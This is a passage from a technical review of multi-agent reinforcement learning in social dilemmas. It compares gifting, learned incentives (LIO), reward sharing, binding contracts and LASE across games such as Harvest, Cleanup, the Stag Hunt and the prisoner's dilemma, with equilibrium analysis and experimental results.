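Lupu and Precup used a version of Harvest with ten agents. Apples work much as in the version described earlier, but the beam removes its target for 25 steps, with no reward penalty for the target or the user. A second beam with the same range delivers a gift, split equally among the agents it reaches. The agents look alike and can't see one another's actions. Each learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action.

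Perolat and colleagues had already studied this game without gifts. Their agents first got better at picking apples and stripped the field, then learned to tag one another out of it so often that only a few were active at any time. The apples lasted and the group recovered because there were fewer pickers, not because the agents had learned restraint.

In Lupu and Precup's experiments, agents without gifts and agents with either kind of budget collapsed to the same extent, roughly between episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Agents with zero-sum gifts dipped only slightly and reached their best level at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. All four groups ended up with about the same return, shared about equally.

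The budget schemes therefore did not help, even though the measure of return favored them by counting gifts as well as apples. Ten agents that each spent a full fixed budget would have raised their average return by 40 without picking any more apples.

#### Why only the costly gifts helped

The agents' early gifts were mostly accidents, because every action is random at the start of training and the share of random actions then falls. Under the zero-sum scheme, the giver loses 1 unit of reward for a random gift whenever another agent is within range, but it can avoid that loss by tagging whoever is in front of it. Lupu and Precup believe that zero-sum agents learned to aim the tagging beam this way, well before they needed it to protect the apples. During most of the period when the other groups were collapsing, these agents fired the beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts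 but still kept more rivals out of the field.

On this account, much of the benefit came from a penalty for standing near other agents rather than from generosity. The penalty happened to teach a skill that the group later needed. The explanation fits the curves, but it depends on the two beams having the same range, so an experiment with different ranges would test it more directly.

Lupu and Precup also found some evidence of real restraint. They took agents saved at different points in training and ran them with both beams switched off. Every group eventually stripped the field, but zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly, and between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 they sometimes left isolated apples alone. The researchers suggest that agents had been using gifts to encourage this. By the end of training, the zero-sum agents were as greedy as the rest.

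Gifting also died out. Zero-sum agents almost stopped giving, and agents with budgets used the gift action mainly as a way to wait once their budget was empty. An agent does best by accepting gifts and spending its own time collecting apples. Lupu and Precup cite the biologist Stephens, who gave two conditions for animals to keep up reciprocal help. The animals must have many chances to help and be able to recognise cheats. Harvest offers plenty of chances, but its agents all look alike, so they cannot single out the ones that never give.

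The trained agents thus behaved in a way that was already possible in the original Harvest, and they hardly used the added gifting action. Gifting changed how soon they learned this behaviour and prevented the collapse during training.

### The stag hunt with gifts

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied zero-sum gifts in games small enough to analyse exactly. Their main example is a Stag Hunt with these payoffs:

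| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, r | 1, 1 |

The payoff for hunting alone, r, is always negative, and Wang and colleagues use it to set the risk. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt described earlier, where r = −2.

If the other player hunts with probability q, hunting is worth 2q + (1 − q)r on average and foraging is worth 1. Hunting is therefore the better choice only if

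q > (1 − r)/(2 − r).

| Risk | r | Hunting pays if the other hunts with probability above | Loss from leaving joint hunting alone | Loss from leaving joint foraging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | −6 | 7/8 | 1 | 7 |
| High | −10 | 11/12 | 1 | 11 |

The last two columns show why foraging is called the risk-dominant equilibrium. A player who switches from joint foraging to hunting while its partner keeps foraging loses much more than one who switches from joint hunting to foraging while its partner keeps hunting, so a player unsure about its partner has good reason to forage.

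The threshold also determines whether naive learners move toward hunting or foraging. The slope of a player's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting is (2 − r)q − (1 − r), which is positive only when q is above the threshold. At medium risk, the slope is −3 for two learners that start by hunting half the time, so both learn to forage. Peysakhovich and Lerer lowered the threshold by making players care about each other's payoffs, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted to get selfish players to hunt.

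#### Why nobody gives at equilibrium

In the version with gifts, each of N players chooses a move and a gift gᵢ, which is zero or more, at the same moment. The gifts change player i's payoff by

σᵢ = −gᵢ + (Σ gⱼ)/(N − 1)

where the sum runs over all the other players. Each player pays for its own gift and gets an equal share of everyone else's. These changes add up to zero, so the players' total payoff depends only on their moves.

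Wang and colleagues first prove a lemma that, in any one-shot game of this kind, making a move with a gift is strictly dominated by making the same move without one. Player i's payoff is the payoff from the moves, plus its share of the others' gifts, minus the cost of its own gift, gᵢ. Only the cost depends on gᵢ, so if the player keeps its move and withholds the gift, its payoff rises by exactly gᵢ, whatever the other players do.

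It follows that no player gives anything in a pure Nash equilibrium, where each player makes one definite choice. Their proposition then matches the pure equilibria of the two games one to one. The proof has two directions:

- **From the original game to the game with gifts.** Take a pure equilibrium of the original game and let every player give nothing. A player can't gain by changing its move, since the moves were already in equilibrium. It can't gain by adding a gift either, because gifts only cost it reward.
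- **From the game with gifts to the original game.** Take a pure equilibrium of the game with gifts. By the lemma, all gifts are zero. If some player could gain by changing its move in the original game, it could make the same change here and gain the same amount, so the original moves must also be in equilibrium.

The lemma also implies that zero-sum gifts don't change mixed equilibria, where players choose at random between moves, because players never use a strictly dominated action in these equilibria.

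#### How gifts can still change the outcome

Gifts may change which equilibrium learners reach even when the equilibria stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that gifts enlarge the basin of attraction of joint hunting, which is the set of starting points that lead to that equilibrium.

When gifts are allowed, each player has four options, because it can hunt or forage and can do either with or without giving a gift. Wang and colleagues gave each option an adjustable parameter, let both players follow the exact gradients of their own payoffs, and tried a grid of starting values. They repeated this for gifts of 1 to 20 at all three levels of risk. Gifts always made joint hunting more frequent, and large gifts helped more than small ones.

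They describe a gift as a form of insurance that makes hunting less risky for the player who receives it. That can't explain the effect in their exact-gradient calculation, because both players choose at the same moment and a player receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages. The gift raises the payoff of all four of the recipient's options equally, so it drops out of the recipient's gradient, as the constant from potential-based shaping does. The effect must come from the reward the giver gives up.

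For example, suppose the risk is medium, the gift is 10, and both players start by hunting 80 per cent of the time and giving in half of all rounds, whatever else they do. Without a gift action, this pair would learn to forage, because 80 per cent is below the threshold of 7/8.

With the gift action, a player averages −4.48 per round, leaving out gifts received, because its own gifts are deducted from its reward. Hunting without a gift yields 0.4 and foraging without a gift yields 1, both far above the average, so learning favours both. But the gradient for each option is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average. The player hunts without giving in 40 per cent of rounds and forages without giving in only 10 per cent, so the parameter for hunting rises at a rate of 0.4 × 4.88 = 1.95 and the one for foraging at 0.1 × 5.48 = 0.55. As the players give up gifts, most of the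 freed probability therefore goes to hunting. If the gradients are followed further, the players' hunting rate passes 7/8 while they still give occasionally. From that point hunting earns more than foraging, and the pair settles on hunting without gifts.

Costly gifts strengthen whichever gift-free option a player already uses more. This matters most when players hunt more than half the time but less often than the threshold requires, because the original payoffs alone would then lead them to forage. However, if a player gives mainly when it hunts, the cost of giving discourages hunting. Most starting points in the original game lead to foraging, so gifts probably still move more pairs of players out of the foraging basin than into it.

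The insurance explanation is more plausible for agents that learn from samples. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the option it has just tried. If it hunts alone and happens to receive a gift of 10, its payoff is 4 instead of −6, and it may keep hunting for longer. It would have received the same gift if it had foraged, but it doesn't observe that.

#### Results with deep Q-networks

Wang and colleagues then trained deep Q-networks without giving them the payoffs in advance. They used gifts of 10 and ran each game from 1,024 random starting points. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the equilibrium best for the group.

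| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Three players, medium risk | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Four players, medium risk | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Ten repeated rounds, medium risk | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Assurance | 56.8 | 63.3 |

Assurance is a milder game in which players who fail to match each other both get 0. In two other games, the equilibria were equally good for the group, and every run reached one with or without gifts.

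Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest, but even there only about one run in five ended in joint hunting. The improvement was small in the groups of three and four, where each player chose one move against all the others. At low risk, the agents did slightly worse with gifts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two extra options made exploration harder, but the drop of 3.4 points across 1,024 runs could also be chance. They also found that riskier games needed larger gifts.

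One training run illustrates the temporary role of gifts. The researchers set both agents' initial value estimates so that they gave gifts often. The agents gave less as training went on, eventually stopped, and ended up hunting together.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Preserving the equilibria helps in a Stag Hunt, where one of them is good, but the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no good equilibrium. Mutual defection with no gifts is the only pure equilibrium with zero-sum gifts, by Wang and colleagues' proposition. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a gift above 2 would more than offset what a player loses by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting. But a player who chooses its gift and its move at the same time can't make the gift depend on the other player's move.

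*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tests gifting as a baseline by adding a step after the prisoner's dilemma in which players, having seen each other's moves, can give away reward. Seeing the moves first is not enough to create a cooperative equilibrium. Once the moves are over, a gift lowers the giver's reward and brings nothing in return, so no player gives in equilibrium. A player who switches to defection therefore has no gift to lose and still gains 2. The paper instead proposes binding transfers, which the players agree to before they move.

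This result changes if giving doesn't reduce the giver's own reward. Suppose each player has a budget of 3 that it can only give away, and both follow the rule "cooperate, then give the other player 3 if it cooperated". Each gets 3 from the game and 3 from its partner, for a total of 6. A player who defects gets 5 and no gift. The rule is an equilibrium because neither defecting nor withholding the gift would increase a player's reward. Gifts from such a budget can therefore remove the dilemma where zero-sum gifts can't, but an outside party has to supply 6 points of new reward to raise the players' combined payoff in the original game by 4.

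Such an equilibrium is hard to learn because an agent with a free budget earns the same in that round whether it rewards cooperation, rewards defection or gives nothing, so its gradient favours none of these. This may partly explain why budgets made no difference in Harvest. Lupu and Precup offer a related explanation, that agents with budgets got no immediate reward or penalty from which to learn how the gift beam worked.

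### Repeated games

The lemma depends on the gift having no later consequences. Christoffersen and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' proposition for their claim that gifting "cannot change the Nash equilibria of a game", but the proposition covers only one-shot games. Wang and colleagues note that a repeated game with gifts can have new equilibria, in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift.

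Suppose that in every round a worker can clean a river, which lowers its own reward by 1 and gives an owner apples worth 3. The owner can affect the worker only through gifts. Without them, the worker never cleans, however patient the two are. Now suppose the owner gives the worker 2 per round as long as the worker has always cleaned, and the worker cleans as long as the owner has always given. Each gains 1 per round. If the worker stops, it saves 1 once but loses 1 in every later round. If the owner stops, it saves 2 once but also loses 1 in every later round. Both keep to the arrangement forever if γ is above two thirds. This equilibrium depends on gifts in every round.

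New equilibria can also be unfair. In ten rounds of the medium-risk Stag Hunt with gifts of 0.5 allowed, suppose one player hunts only if the other gave it 0.5 in the previous round, and after any missed gift both forage until the end. The other player does better by giving, because it earns 15.5 over the ten rounds instead of the 10 it would earn from foraging throughout. The player who demands the gifts earns 24.5. Without the demand, each would have earned 20 from joint hunting.

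In Wang and colleagues' own repeated experiment, each gift reduces the giver's reward by 10, which is too much for an arrangement like this. A player who withholds the last gift keeps that 10. The partner can respond only by refusing to hunt in the remaining rounds, of which there are at most nine, and each refusal reduces the giver's reward by at most 1. So no equilibrium of that game includes a gift that a player actually gives. The rise from 0 to 19.7 per cent probably has the same cause as in the one-shot game, a change in how the agents learn. Wang and colleagues call these repeated-game results preliminary.

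Economists have studied repeated games with payments in more detail. Fong and Surti (2009), in *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, analyse an infinitely repeated dilemma in which the players can pay each other and may differ in patience. They find that when both players are patient enough, the best equilibria involve full cooperation, and the less patient player keeps paying the more patient one. When their patience differs greatly, the best equilibria may not involve full cooperation, even if cooperation would maximise the players' total payoff in each round. Payments persist in these equilibria, unlike the gifts in the Stag Hunt, which agents abandoned during training.

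#### Learners that do not find these equilibria

Learning agents may not reach an equilibrium with gifts even when one exists. Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, tested zero-sum and fixed-budget gifts in three games of 50 rounds each. Their Q-learners used simulated quantum circuits in place of ordinary neural networks. Each gift was worth 1, and agents in the fixed-budget scheme could give ten gifts per episode.

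In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, zero-sum agents soon stopped giving and ended in mutual defection, as agents without gifts did. Agents with a budget had brief periods of cooperation but did poorly overall. In the repeated Stag Hunt, zero-sum agents did not learn to hunt after seeing their partner cooperate, although agents trained with most other methods did. Agents with a budget had partial success. In Chicken, one zero-sum agent ended up exploiting the other almost all the time.

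These results are weak evidence against gifting in repeated games in general. The agents saw both players' previous moves but not their gifts, so they could not follow a rule such as "cooperate if the other player paid". The gifts were also only a tenth the size of those Wang and colleagues used. Finally, the quantum learners performed poorly in a version of Harvest without gifts, where they did worse than an ordinary neural network and spent long periods below the level of random play.

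### When giving is not a choice

Some later methods keep the name or form of a gift, but giving is no longer a decision the agent makes to increase its reward. This changes the equilibria even when the total reward stays the same.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, for example, follows the zero-sum rule. Each agent divides its extrinsic reward into shares, keeps one and gives the rest to the other agents. But it sets each share according to its estimate of its social relationship with the recipient, so it can continue to give even if it would earn more by keeping everything. If two players in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma each give away half of their reward, they learn from the same rewards as prosocial agents that weigh both players' rewards equally. Cooperating then becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

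*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) presents DRIVE, a protocol that adjusts agents' rewards using the differences between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this in effect swaps the payoffs of an exploiter and its victim. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who exploits a cooperator would get 0 and the cooperator would get 5, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice. The swap leaves the total reward for that outcome at 5.

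Kölle and colleagues also tested a protocol in which agents exchange tokens by a fixed rule. An agent sends its neighbours a rewarding token when its own situation is stable or improving. Each neighbour replies with a positive token if its own situation, counting the token it received, is good enough, and with a negative token otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that judged their situation by expected future reward both cooperated in more than 87 per cent of rounds. The same kind of learner had defected when giving was voluntary and reduced the giver's own reward. Sending a token under the protocol does not reduce the sender's reward, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fixed rule from that of the extra reward.

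In Wang and colleagues' lemma, the original equilibria remain because each gift is deducted from the giver's own reward and the giver is free to withhold it, not because total reward is conserved.

### How far the objection applies to gifting

Gifting always adds an action, so Khan and colleagues are literally right that it alters the game. Its effect on the agents' objectives is less clear. A gifting agent still maximises its own reward and has no added concern for others, but that reward now includes the gifts it receives.

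Adding voluntary zero-sum gifts to a one-shot game is mostly harmless. As with prosocial rewards in a Stag Hunt, a designer can remove the gift action after training without giving agents that hunt together a reason to stop. Wang and colleagues therefore treat gifts as something that agents need only during training. But such gifts help only where a good equilibrium already exists.

The objection is stronger when cooperation depends on continued payment. In the game with the worker and the owner, the worker stops cleaning if a designer removes the gift action. The agents have solved a game that allows payment, and whether this counts as a solution depends on whether they can pay each other where they will be used. Two companies' agents may be able to transfer money, so the game with gifts may describe their situation better than the game without them. A number that one training program adds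 to another agent's reward is a payment only if the other agent's owner also values it.

Someone must also supply the reward in free budgets. In Lupu and Precup's version of Harvest, ten fixed budgets of 40 can add as many as 400 points per episode to the original game.

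## Learned incentives and binding transfers

A gift usually benefits the giver only after the recipient has changed its behaviour, which can take many episodes of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, so an agent with a gift action mostly sees giving reduce its own reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes agents that calculate how their gifts will change what the recipients learn, a method called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others).

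### How an LIO agent learns what to pay for

Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward for each of the others. Each reward ranges from zero to a fixed maximum, which was 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the other games, so an agent cannot use the incentive function to punish others.

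Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each gets its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others' incentive functions give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy by policy gradient, using this total.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own extrinsic return in the second episode.

The fourth step is the unusual one. Let η₁ be the parameters of agent 1's incentive function, θ₂′ the parameters of agent 2's policy after its update, and J₁ agent 1's extrinsic return in the second episode. By the chain rule,

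∂J₁/∂η₁ = (∂θ₂′/∂η₁) · (∂J₁/∂θ₂′)

The first factor measures how a different incentive would have changed agent 2's update. Agent 1 can compute it because the incentive appears in the formula for that update. The second factor measures how a change in agent 2's policy affects agent 1's return, and agent 1 estimates it from the second episode. If there are several recipients, agent 1 multiplies the two factors for each recipient and adds up the results.

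In the one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q, and agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount c for cooperating and d for defecting. Agent 2's reward changes with q at a rate of c − d − 1 − p, so a higher c makes agent 2 cooperate more after its update, and a higher d makes it cooperate less. Agent 1's own payoff, 1 + 4q − p − pq, rises with q at a rate of 4 − p, which is always positive, so agent 1 keeps raising c and lowering d. Once c exceeds d by more than 2, cooperating is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does.

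Yang and colleagues use much the same argument to prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in a dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. The proof assumes exact gradients and leaves out the cost of giving rewards.

### An incentive the giver's policy does not pay for

The full method penalizes only the incentive function for giving, by subtracting α times the discounted total of the rewards it has given from its objective. The giver's policy learns from extrinsic reward and the incentives it receives, with nothing deducted. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not be penalized because it does not determine what to give.

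The weight α was 1 in one of their games, 0.0001 in Cleanup and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup, giving another agent the maximum of 2 therefore counted as a loss of 0.0002 for the giver. The researchers found that α had to be set carefully, because a large value drives the incentives to zero before recipients have had time to respond.

LIO adds a channel through which every agent can send new reward to every other agent, so the recipients learn from changed payoffs. The incentive function can also see the other agents' actions. Yang and colleagues themselves write that learning incentive functions "continuously modifies the set of equilibria". *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* objects, much as Khan and colleagues do, that LIO partly alters the original game because its incentives are not deducted from the giver's own reward.

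The effect is easy to see when only one player uses the method. Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The naive learner ended up cooperating while the LIO agent defected, so the naive learner's extrinsic reward was close to −3 per round and the LIO agent's was close to 0. Two naive learners would have got −2 each. The naive learner cooperated because it also received incentives of up to 3 per round, which were not subtracted from the LIO agent's reward. If the naive learner's owner cares only about the original payoffs, the LIO agent has exploited them.

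Free incentives change who bears the cost in this game, but a real payment could have had a similar effect on behaviour. A partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the other player, and the partner needs only slightly more than 1 to prefer cooperating. An LIO agent that actually paid that amount would still come out ahead, and its partner would be slightly better off than under mutual defection.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

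Two LIO agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma came close to mutual cooperation. They did about as well as agents using LOLA, an opponent-shaping algorithm that affects its partner's learning only through moves in the game.

Yang and colleagues designed a second game, Escape Room, in which some agents must do an unrewarded job. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever. It loses 1 for any move that doesn't get it out. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two agents, where one must pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, where two must. LIO groups came close to both totals across 20 runs. Naive learners either stayed where they were or all went for the door. Naive learners and LOLA agents that were given a gift action sometimes solved the problem, but their results varied widely between runs.

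This comparison favours LIO somewhat, because baseline agents lose the full value of the gifts they give, while nothing is deducted from the reward for an LIO agent's policy. The difference matters less in Escape Room than in Cleanup, because α was 1 only in Escape Room.

In another version of Escape Room, only one agent could gain from the door and the other could only pull the lever. An LIO agent paired with a naive learner soon brought their total reward close to 9, whereas LOLA with the same kind of partner succeeded in 2 of 20 runs. But the naive learner's average reward, including incentives, was below the zero it would have got by staying still. Early incentives had taught it to pull the lever. By the time the incentives no longer offset the penalty for moving, it was exploring too little to discover that stopping was better.

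The Cleanup experiments used pairs of agents on small maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, without a beam for punishing others. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their collective return approached that of a central controller trained on the pair's joint reward. Standard agents also learned to clean, but then both left the river to compete for apples.

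To see which actions the apple collector rewarded, the researchers tested its incentive function on scripted partners. For much of training, the function gave a larger reward to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because the collector's real partner had stopped missing, so the collector no longer encountered misses to compare with successful cleaning.

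Later comparisons have been less favourable to LIO. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* reports that LIO did poorly in four games, including a Cleanup with four agents, and that its maximum payment had to be set by hand for each game. Yang and colleagues suggest that LIO compares well with the influence reward, because LIO beat inequity aversion, which had outscored the influence reward in the original Cleanup. Inequity aversion did outscore the influence version with visible actions, but it scored lower than the version with a learned model of other agents.

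### Agreeing to share payoffs

An alternative to learning what to pay for each action is to agree before the game to share everything. Suppose each player in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma keeps a share s of its payoff and hands the rest to the other player. Their payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 5 − 5s, 5s |
| **Defect** | 5s, 5 − 5s | 1, 1 |

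Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5s, so s can be at most 0.6. Against a defector, the condition is 5 − 5s ≥ 1, so s can be at most 0.8. Cooperation is therefore a dominant strategy once each player hands over 40 per cent of its payoff. At exactly 40 per cent, a player facing a cooperator is indifferent, so in practice the players would hand over slightly more.

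These numbers are the same as for prosocial agents with α = 1 − s, but here the payoff is actually transferred. If a player cooperates and its partner defects, the player's owner gets 0 with a prosocial player but 2 under the agreement. An owner who cares only about their own income therefore has a reason to sign, provided the other owner signs too.

If player 1 alone commits to hand over 40 per cent of its reward, it still does better by defecting. Player 2 then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting, so it cooperates. Player 1 keeps 3, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation, but player 2 gets 2 instead of 3, so the pair earns 5 in total instead of 6.

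Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use such agreements both to resolve dilemmas and to measure how severe they are. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share of their rewards that players can keep, if they all keep the same share, while cooperation remains dominant. For the dilemma above it is 0.6. The general self-interest level lets each player promise different shares to different players, so that transfers can go where they have the most effect. The players commit only once, before the game, so the method can work between strangers in a single round, without punishment or any record of past behaviour.

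They also criticise intrinsic rewards, much as Khan and colleagues do, because designers often do not explain where the extra reward comes from and a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt it. Reward transfer avoids the first problem because it uses only rewards already in the game.

Willis and colleagues found that games that look alike can require very different amounts of sharing, and two examples show why. In both, players keep a share s of their own rewards and split the rest equally among the others. In the group dilemma from *Leading the Pack*, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives 2 to each other player. Players gain by cooperating when 2(1 − s) > s, so they can keep up to two thirds of their rewards, regardless of how many players there are. Now suppose players contribute to a public pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all n players. They gain by contributing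 only if s is below 2/n, so four players can keep up to half of their rewards and ten only up to a fifth.

### Measuring the dilemma in Harvest and Cleanup

A grid world has no payoff table from which to calculate these levels. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate them by training agents with different amounts of sharing. With n agents, each learns from

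R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own extrinsic return and the sum covers the other agents. At s = 1 the agents are selfish, and at s = 1/n they all learn from the group's average.

The researchers used versions of Harvest and Cleanup from Melting Pot, each with seven agents. They began training with one agent and added the others one at a time, keeping s at 1, so that the agents learned to act selfishly in a group. In Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apples, but larger groups ate them all. The researchers then lowered s in stages to find the largest value at which the collective return was not significantly worse than the best they measured.

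| Game | Estimated self-interest level | Smallest share handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 67 to 71 per cent |
| Cleanup | 0.25 to 0.29 | 71 to 75 per cent |

In Harvest, the average collective return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. At s = 0.29, an agent still values its own apple about two and a half times as much as an apple that goes to any one other agent. In Cleanup, agents had cleaned only when the apples ran out, but they divided the work differently once they shared enough. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full-time and collected no apples, because it received part of what the others collected.

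These estimates depend on how the agents learn as well as on the games' payoffs. They come from five training runs per game, all using the learning algorithm PPO and starting with agents that already behaved selfishly. When Willis and colleagues instead started with agents that knew the world but had never met another agent, groups cooperated at a slightly higher s, though they learned more slowly. The estimates indicate how much sharing it takes to get selfish agents to start cooperating, which may be more than cooperative agents need to keep cooperating.

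A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was meant to be a dilemma but apparently was not. Agents choose between red mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that benefit the group, and eating one kind makes more of that kind grow. Sharing did not raise the collective return. Green mushrooms, whose reward is split among everyone, were the better choice even for a selfish agent, because they spread and other agents then ate more of them. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of other players did not learn this and ate mostly red mushrooms. A low collective return in a complex game therefore does not prove that the agents' interests conflict.

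### Formal contracts

Sharing applies to all rewards, including those unrelated to the dilemma. Christoffersen and colleagues use more specific agreements, in which transfers of reward depend on agents' actions and the state of the world. In Cleanup, for example, one agent might offer another a fixed amount of reward for every patch of waste it removes.

Before the game starts, a designated agent proposes a contract and every other agent accepts or rejects it. If any agent rejects it, all of them play the original game. If all accept, they play with the agreed payments added to their rewards. The payments sum to zero, and the agents remain free to take any action. The contract may also include a single payment on signing.

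In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, a suitable contract makes a defector pay 2.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2.5 instead of the 3 from cooperating, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2.5 instead of the 1 from defecting, so cooperation is dominant. Both players should accept the contract, since each expects 3 with it and 1 without it. Voluntary zero-sum gifts cannot make cooperation dominant in a one-shot game.

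Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result for games in which all agents see the full state. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total return. Subgame perfection is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it requires that no player could gain by deviating, whatever state the game is in. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

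The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other players will accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as without one. The proposer can collect the rest through the signing payment, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. In the dilemma above, it could demand 2 for signing and end up with 5, leaving the other player with 1. The outcome is efficient, but the proposer gets the entire gain from cooperating. The researchers acknowledge that this can be unfair.

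They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents with PPO. They report that in games including Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with a procedure designed for contracts achieved returns close to, or better than, those of a central controller choosing every agent's actions.

#### Who enforces a contract?

In this model, an agent cannot break a contract, because the program changes the agents' rewards automatically once everyone has accepted. Outside a training program, somebody has to establish what each party did and enforce payment. The 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues mentions reputation and legal contracts as possible ways to hold parties to their commitments.

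The type of contract determines what the enforcer needs to know. A contract for cleaning requires a reliable record of who removed which waste. A contract to share income requires only each party's total income, but a party may hide some of it. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a proportion of their profits so that each has less reason to overfish. Enforcing such a contract would require audits, but not watching every boat.

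Contracts add a negotiation stage, actions for proposing and accepting, and enforceable payments, so the agents play a modified game. Each agent still maximises only its own reward, and the payments move reward between agents without changing the total. As with continuing gifts, cooperation lasts only while payment is possible, so contracts do not show how agents could cooperate where nobody enforces agreements.

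#### When promises need nobody's consent

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied players who can make binding promises, before a game, to pay each other depending on how they play. They found that the players do not always reach an efficient outcome, even if they have complete information and making promises costs nothing.

The 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose each player has promised to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. Both then cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. But player 1 could do better with a different promise. It could offer to pay 1.1 if it defects and player 2 cooperates, and to pay 3 whenever it cooperates itself. Player 2's promise stays the same. The payoffs become:

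| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2.1, 3.9 | −0.9, 5.9 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 has reduced its own payoff from cooperating so much that it will certainly defect. Player 2 then cooperates, because doing so gives it 1.1 instead of 1. Player 1 gets 3.9 instead of 3, and the total falls from 6 to 5. Player 2 has the same opportunity, so the original pair of promises is not stable.

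Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring everyone to consent to a single contract, so neither player can add a promise of its own that changes the other's incentives. Their result therefore depends on how agreements are made as well as on whether payments are enforced.

### Paying according to contribution

LASE, the zero-sum method from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, needs no negotiation. The share of its reward that agent i gives to agent j is

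wᵢⱼ = [Q(actual actions) − average Q over j's possible actions] / M

where Q is i's estimate of its own future return. The average weights each of j's possible actions by how likely i thinks it was. M is N − 1 times the difference between the best and worst values that j's action could have produced for i, where N is the number of agents. If the result is negative, i gives nothing, so no other agent can receive more than 1/(N − 1) of i's reward.

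An agent therefore gives away more of its reward when it expected help less. Suppose, in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, that only immediate payoffs count and that i expects j to cooperate with probability q. If i defects and j cooperates, i's payoff is 5, while its average payoff from defecting is 5q + (1 − q). The difference is 4(1 − q), and M is 4 with two players, so i gives away a share of 1 − q. It gives half of its reward if q is 0.5 but only a tenth if q is 0.9.

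This weakens the incentive as cooperation becomes normal. A player who defects against a trusted cooperator keeps nearly all of the 5. With these payoffs, and ignoring later rounds, two players with accurate expectations would end up cooperating two thirds of the time. In the paper's dilemma, where the temptation to defect was much smaller, a pair of LASE agents cooperated about 93 per cent of the time.

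In Cleanup with four LASE agents, one agent did all the cleaning and earned no extrinsic reward, but it received the largest gifts. After gifts, the group scored about 0.80 on a measure of equality (1 means equal rewards), compared with 0.50 for a group trained on the collective return. In another test, a single LASE agent got one of three standard learners to clean. Four standard learners would have earned almost nothing. With scripted partners, the LASE agent gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only went after apples.

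LASE adds transfers to the original game, and its agents need to observe one another's actions. The three standard learners' rewards included gifts, so the test shows what giving gifts to others can achieve rather than how to get them to clean in the original game.

### Incentives that scale with the rewards

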